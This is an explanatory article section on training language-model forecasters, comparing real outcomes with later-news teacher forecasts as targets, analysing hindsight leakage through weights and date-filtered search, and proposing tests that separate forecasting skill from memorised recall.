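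A forecaster can also become better calibrated and still have little useful skill. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to search and forecast on 2,113 Polymarket questions, then tested it on 265 that resolved later. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and its Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256. But always answering 50% would have scored better still, at 0.250, and the market scored 0.189. The questions were hard because the researchers had excluded those on which the market was nearly certain.

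### How outcome training can cause overconfidence

Outcome training can make a model overconfident even with a reward that favours honesty. Standard GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. The analysis in *AlphaBet* shows that, with large groups, this can move the student toward the wrong probabilities. If q(k) is the true probability of outcome k and σ(k) is the spread of the rewards when k happens, the student moves toward a forecast proportional to

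q(k) / σ(k).

If the student's answers for the bill are close to the correct 72.3%, their Brier rewards vary 2.6 times as much when the bill fails as when it passes. Dividing the rewards by their spread weakens the training signal from failures, so the student's forecast moves toward 87%. The imbalance grows as the forecast rises. In the AlphaBet experiments, this division made forecasts too extreme but barely affected accuracy. *Future-as-Label* and Chandak and colleagues omit the division.

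### What the gains show about hindsight

In all these studies, the training signal contained information nobody had on the forecast date. In the studies that separated training and test questions by date, the models still became better calibrated on events whose outcomes they couldn't have memorized during training. So using hindsight in the training target doesn't by itself produce a model that only recalls past outcomes.

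This is encouraging for distillation from later news, but it doesn't show that distillation would work as well. Real outcomes give the true frequency when averaged over enough similar questions, whereas a teacher's forecasts also contain its mistakes in reading the news. Unlike outcomes, the teacher's forecasts can also contain details from the news, such as a committee's vote of 14 to 9, that a student could learn to repeat.

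### Outcomes and later forecasts compared

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to proposing the distillation method. It suggests labelling an earlier question with the model's own later prediction or a later market price, alongside real outcomes, but it is a position paper and doesn't test the idea.

Forecasts made after reading later news are available before the outcomes are. GLM-4.5-Air came out in July 2025, and AlphaBet's training questions ran until the following February, but a teacher could have supplied targets within weeks. Waiting for outcomes can also distort the data. Suppose 100 questions ask whether something will happen by 2030, and 10 of the events have already happened. Only those 10 questions have resolved, all to yes, so a student trained only on resolved questions learns that such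 events always happen. A teacher can give a forecast for all 100. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* instead avoids the wait by training on open questions and having a judge model grade the answers against a rubric.

Outcomes are a noisier training signal than probabilities. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured the effect of this noise with school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One model trained on the answers themselves. Another trained on simulated event outcomes, which Levy produced by treating each answer as a percentage probability and randomly drawing 100 (the event happened) or 0 (it didn't). After 512 examples, the first model gave the right number about 75% of the time and the second about 65%. A model rewarded only for correct formatting reached about 67.5%, so training on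 the random outcomes was no better than training on formatting alone.

Levy also trained small models on Polymarket prices, and they came closer to those prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Models trained on real outcomes ended up answering 50% to everything, but they used different questions and a different source of information. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that dividing by the standard deviation weakened the results of training on outcomes. Even the mathematics test overstates the benefit of soft targets, because its soft targets were exactly right, whereas a teacher that has read the May news gives 99% or 10%, which is nearly as noisy as the outcome.

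Less noise often comes with more bias, a trade-off that Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, also describe for outcomes and market prices. Suppose the teacher is 5 points too optimistic about every bill but otherwise calibrated. If R is the uncertainty left after it reads the news and b is its bias, outcomes give the more accurate average once the number of similar bills exceeds

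R / b².

That happens after about 14 bills with May documents and about 75 with mid-April documents. Later forecasts are therefore most useful for rare kinds of question, where the developer has few outcomes to learn from.

Recorded outcomes can also be wrong, because models usually determine them. When Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the source articles, it reached the recorded answers for 95% of their training questions. If 5% of yes-or-no labels were wrong at random, a student would learn to predict about 70% for a bill with a 72.3% chance, which hardly matters, but almost 7% for an event with a 2% chance.

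A probability also gives more information about a single question than an outcome does, because an outcome can't show how close the result was. Xu and colleagues warn that training on single outcomes may reward arguments that merely rationalise the result. Open-ended questions reduce this risk, since a model is much less likely to guess a name correctly by luck than to guess a yes-or-no answer.

Both kinds of target let the student memorise individual bills. *Future-as-Label* trained for 160 steps of 32 questions and used each question exactly once, so its model had little opportunity to memorise them. Chandak and colleagues went through their questions five times and still saw gains on later events. A student that copied a teacher's written arguments over five passes would have far more to memorise, as the experiments with invented facts showed.

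### Using both kinds of target

For company mergers, Jajal and colleagues train a model on a target that blends the actual outcome with the probability that share prices implied seven days after the forecast date. Fine-tuning on this target and on arguments written with hindsight cut the calibration error from 0.089 to 0.039. They found a loss of 0.032 when the arguments were written without hindsight, but this doesn't show how much the blended target contributed.

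The best blend depends on how much data the developer has. With n similar questions and the biased teacher above, the weight on outcomes that minimises the expected squared error is

w = nb² / (nb² + R).

For mid-April documents and a bias of 5 points, this gives outcomes 21% of the weight when there are 20 questions and 93% when there are 1,000. A developer could therefore rely on the teacher for unusual questions and on outcomes for common ones.

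A developer can also use resolved questions to correct the teacher's forecasts before using them to label open questions. The developer compares the teacher's old forecasts with what happened, then subtracts the average error from its new ones. With May documents, measuring that error to within a standard error of 5 points takes about 14 resolved bills, compared with 80 to estimate the pass rate from outcomes alone. The correction works only if the teacher's average error is the same on the open questions.

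If the student writes out its forecast, the developer can use the teacher's probability t to reward it. The student writes its own argument from the April evidence, states a probability p, and receives a reward of −(p − t)². Its average reward is highest when it answers 72.3%, the average of the teacher's forecasts, whereas training it to copy the teacher's text would lead it to write 99% or 10%. Levy trained on market prices in much the same way.

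A model can also be trained on the two targets in sequence, with outcomes last so that they can correct the teacher's errors. Chandak and colleagues tried a similar order, though their teacher had not read later news. They first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the reasoning of another model, Grok-3-mini, and then trained it on outcomes. The resulting model was more accurate and much better calibrated than one trained only on outcomes, but its Brier score was slightly worse.

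## Tests that separate forecasting skill from recall

A trained student that does well on questions from last spring may have become a better judge of evidence, or it may have learned how last spring turned out. Models can't reliably ignore what they know from after the forecast date when told to, so the easiest test, giving the student that instruction and checking whether it still does well, isn't a reliable way to tell which happened.

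### Asking a model to forget

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to answer 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus using only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, when all the questions were still open. Of these questions, 201 had resolved before every model's knowledge cutoff, so all nine might know the answers. The other 276 resolved after all the cutoffs. A model that could follow the instruction would do equally well on both sets.

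All nine models did better on the questions whose outcomes they might have known. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier score. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress.

The later questions were only slightly harder for human forecasters on Metaculus, who scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. The researchers also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions whose outcomes neither model could have seen in training, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

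Reading a model's argument doesn't reveal the leak either. GPT-4o checked the arguments for references to anything after the date in the instruction and found none in about 98% of them. Models trained to reason at length made the fewest such references but had the larger remaining gap, 0.097 compared with 0.067 for the others. A remembered outcome can influence the forecast even if the argument cites only evidence from before the instructed date.

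Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, arguing that such ceasefires are rare. A careful forecaster with no hindsight could have given the same estimate for the same reason.

The instruction is even less likely to work on a student of later news, because its training rewarded it for doing the opposite.

### Why the overall score can hide recall

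Another check compares a model's scores before and after its knowledge cutoff. *Can LLMs Predict the Future* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models this way on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, without giving them any news. About half the questions had resolved by the end of 2024, and the rest resolved on or after 30 June 2025. If the models had mostly been recalling outcomes, their scores should have been much worse on the newer questions, but the four Claude models scored between 0.196 and 0.220 on the older questions and between 0.183 and 0.192 on the newer ones.

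The researchers conclude that prominent events are easy to remember but hard to predict. They used trading volume as a rough measure of prominence. On the older questions, each Claude model scored better on the most heavily traded third than on the least traded third, by 0.005 to 0.026. On the newer questions, each model scored worse on the most heavily traded third, by 0.005 to 0.019.

The average also hid changes that offset each other. A Brier score splits into

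Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Here reliability measures calibration error, resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, and uncertainty depends only on the share of events that happen. For Claude Opus, reliability − resolution + uncertainty was 0.023 − 0.048 + 0.233 on the older questions and 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 on the newer ones. The model separated the newer events less well, as one would expect if it could no longer rely on memory. But it was better calibrated on them, and their outcomes were easier to guess from their overall frequency.

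This evidence for recall is only suggestive. Qwen 32B showed the same reversal with trading volume, though the researchers place both periods after its cutoff, so recall can't be the cause there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a listed cutoff of January 2026, so at least 480 of its 1,152 "newer" questions resolved before its training data ended. Any comparison of old and new questions is open to such doubts, because the questions differ in more than what the model may have seen.

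### Later news in the student's prompt

Tests on past questions can also go wrong if later news gets into the student's prompt. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues checked the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo. For 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page that passed the filter contained major information from after the chosen date. The pages directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. A model given the leaky pages had a Brier score of 0.10, compared with 0.24 when its documents had no leaks.

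*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways that date-limited search can leak later information. Publishers update pages without changing the date, and an old article may appear next to a sidebar of current headlines. The ranking of old pages can also leak information, because it reflects what the search engine learned from later events. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

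Deleting the pages that obviously leak only partly solves the problem, because the original version of an edited page may have pointed toward the wrong outcome. In that case, deleting the page removes a misleading source that the forecaster would have faced.

The choice of questions can also give away answers. Suppose a developer in 2025 tests a model on questions from 2021 that have since resolved, including whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could not yet have resolved "yes". If the model can identify the test year, it can deduce that the answer is "no". Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend using only questions for which either answer could be confirmed by the time of the test.

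A dated archive solves much of the search problem by storing pages as they once were, but the developer still has to date them correctly. In Forecast-Dojo, Ye and colleagues use the date in the publisher's metadata, or the date a crawler saved the page if that metadata is missing. If a publisher edited an article after publication but before the crawler saved it, the text may be newer than its metadata date. *The Corroboration Illusion* avoids this problem by using only the crawler's date.

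Time Portal, a recent commercial archive from the startup Epochal, covers more than a trillion web pages from the past 30 years, according to Constantin (2026) in *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future*. Agents work in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) whose clock and software match the chosen date. Epochal had agents forecast 347 open questions from the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, then repeated the forecasts in the archive weeks later.

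The errors in the two runs had a correlation of 0.98, according to TradingCenter's *Epochal lancia Time Portal e presenta un test su 347 quesiti*. The correlation was 0.49 for agents without web access and 0.16 for agents that used the current web after the events had resolved. TradingCenter notes that 0.98 measures how similar the two runs were, not how accurate the forecasts were.

The result suggests that an archive can recreate what an agent would have found on a past date. But the archive controls only the prompt. Xu and colleagues distinguish leaks through the model's inputs from "parametric leakage", where the information is already in the weights. A student that memorised the May news could still use it when searching an archive from April.

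### Five proposed tests

The five tests below are a proposal, and nobody appears to have run them together on a student trained with later news. Each compares the student with the model it started from. The table shows what to expect if the student has learned to judge evidence better, recalls the documents, or has picked up false certainty, which means sounding sure without knowing the facts.

| Test | Better judgement | Recall | False certainty |
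|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that resolve after the newest training document | Better Brier score | No gain | Worse score, with extreme forecasts |
| Paired questions, one answered in the documents | Similar gains on both | Large gain on the answered question only | Too confident on both |
| Documents altered to reverse an event | Forecast barely changes | Forecast flips | Forecast is extreme with either version |
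| Simulated worlds | Close to the true probability in new cases | Close to the outcome in training cases only | Too extreme in new cases |
| More passes and later documents | Calibration on new questions improves, then levels off | Answered questions pull away from new ones | Calibration on new questions gets worse |

A real student may well show a mixture of these patterns.

### Questions that resolve after the newest document

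If the latest article the teacher read is from 30 June, the developer should use questions that open in July or later and record the student's forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. Forecasters trained on real outcomes have already passed similar tests on later events.

The test needs roughly 250 to 430 questions for an improvement of 0.02 in the Brier score to reach two standard errors, judging by how much scores varied in two of the paired comparisons that Li, Li and Cong report.

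The questions should also come from several periods. Paleka and colleagues point out that one election can affect the answers to many questions, so a forecaster that treats a candidate with a 50% chance as the certain winner has an even chance of an excellent score. Repeating the test around different elections would expose this overconfidence.

The student may forecast well because it learned newer facts from the teacher, even if its judgement has not improved. For example, knowing who won an election in May would help it forecast events in July. To check this, the developer can train another copy of the model to remember the same documents, using ordinary questions and answers about them. If the student forecasts better than this copy, newer background knowledge is unlikely to be the whole reason.

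### Paired questions

For this test, the developer pairs questions that share a topic, forecast date and kind of early evidence, such as questions about two bills before the same committee. A coin toss decides which bill goes into the training set, with its May articles. The developer keeps the other bill, and every article that mentions it, out of training. Because the choice is random, the share of questions that resolve yes should differ between the two groups only by chance.

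Suppose 70% of the events happen in each group, and the April evidence doesn't indicate which ones. After training, the student assigns 95% to an answered question and 70% to its untouched twin. The 70% is correct, so training has not made the student overconfident in general. The extra 25 points come from the documents, but that alone doesn't show the student has memorized the outcome. The developer also has to check the student's forecasts on answered questions where the event didn't happen.

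| Answered questions | Brier score | Untouched twins | Brier score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for all | 0.210 | 70% for all | 0.210 | Good judgement, no recall |
| 95% if the event happened, 12% if it didn't | 0.006 | 70% for all | 0.210 | Recall of the outcomes |
| 95% for all | 0.273 | 70% for all | 0.210 | A belief that events in the documents happen |
| 95% for all | 0.273 | 95% for all | 0.273 | General overconfidence |

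In the second row, the student's forecasts for the answered questions still average 70%, so a developer who looked only at averages would miss the recall. In the third row, the student is far too confident but has not learned any outcomes. Its teacher may have treated all news coverage as a sign that the event would happen.

A simple measure separates these cases. Let D be the average forecast for events that happened minus the average forecast for events that didn't. Then

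recall = D(answered questions) − D(untouched twins).

This is 83 percentage points in the second row and zero in the others.

The developer can also ask the questions without any news. *Reading or Remembering* (2026), a study of models that interpret central-bank statements, uses a similar check in which a model gets only a date and a question about an outcome it could have learned only from later text. The study notes that comparing the answers with chance assumes an uninformed model guesses at random. The untouched twins avoid this assumption because they show how the student answers questions about similar bills whose outcomes it has never learned.

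### Documents altered to reverse an event

In a stronger test, the developer trains two students that differ only in the documents their teachers read for, say, 200 of the questions. For one question, the first teacher reads that the committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 9, and the second reads that it rejected the bill by the same margin. Both students then receive the same April prompt.

The two forecasts should be almost the same if the student only learned how such bills usually fare, but should point in opposite directions if it memorised the documents' message. The altered event never happened, so the student can't have learned about it from its original training data or anywhere else except the documents.

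Some students will fall between these extremes. In the earlier simple model of repeated updates, one update in each direction leaves the two forecasts 1.8 points apart, and 20 leave them 31 points apart. The size of the difference therefore measures memorisation.

The developer should reverse equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable events. Otherwise, the altered documents would change the average that the student learns for all bills, and the student's forecasts could change even if it had memorised nothing. The developer should also confirm that the teacher's forecast changes, because the student can't learn the reversal from a teacher that disregards the altered article.

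This works best for minor events. Reversing the result of a general election would require changing thousands of other documents, and any the developer missed could reveal the real outcome.

### Simulated worlds with known probabilities

In a simulated world, the developer chooses the probabilities. A program could generate bills, draw each committee's decision and final vote at random, and have a language model write the April and May articles. With the rates from the bill example, the correct April forecast would be exactly 72.3%.

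Errors are much easier to see in the simulation because the developer can compare the student's forecast with the true probability. With real bills, a five-point error in the average forecast would reach two standard errors only after about 320 outcomes.

The program can also write many versions of May for the same April prompt, while real news provides only one. The developer could train one student with a single version of May for each prompt and another with 20. If only the first is overconfident on its training prompts, it has probably memorised individual histories. If both are overconfident, the likely cause is a loss such as reverse KL, or the teacher's written arguments.

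Simulated articles are tidier than real ones, and the student may learn the program's rules without getting better at reading news. A good result would show that the training method can produce correct probabilities, but the developer would still need to test the student on real questions.

### Passes over the data and the lateness of the documents

The last test shows when memorisation begins. The developer saves a copy of the student after 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 passes through the training questions. Separate training runs use documents from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way to the deadline, or from after it. The developer plots each copy's calibration error on the answered questions and on their untouched twins. *Reading or Remembering* makes a similar comparison across models from one family whose training data end at different dates.

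If the student memorises, the two curves should separate as the number of training passes increases, and sooner when the targets come from later documents, which make them more extreme. If the student instead learns false certainty, its calibration on the untouched twins should worsen after only a few passes.

The developer should also plot the teacher's calibration, because a teacher can make mistakes even with very late documents, and a student that copies those mistakes has a different problem from one that memorises. In one set of *ForecastCompass* experiments, giving a model information from after the events resolved lowered its average Brier score from 0.150 to 0.109, still far from a perfect score of 0. The researchers warn that hindsight can make such a model overconfident.

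The developer should plot the Brier score too, because calibration can favour the less useful forecaster. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, one of 100 cardinals at a conclave will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. The second forecaster's calibration looks worse, because one in five of the 10% forecasts comes true, but the Brier score is better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.
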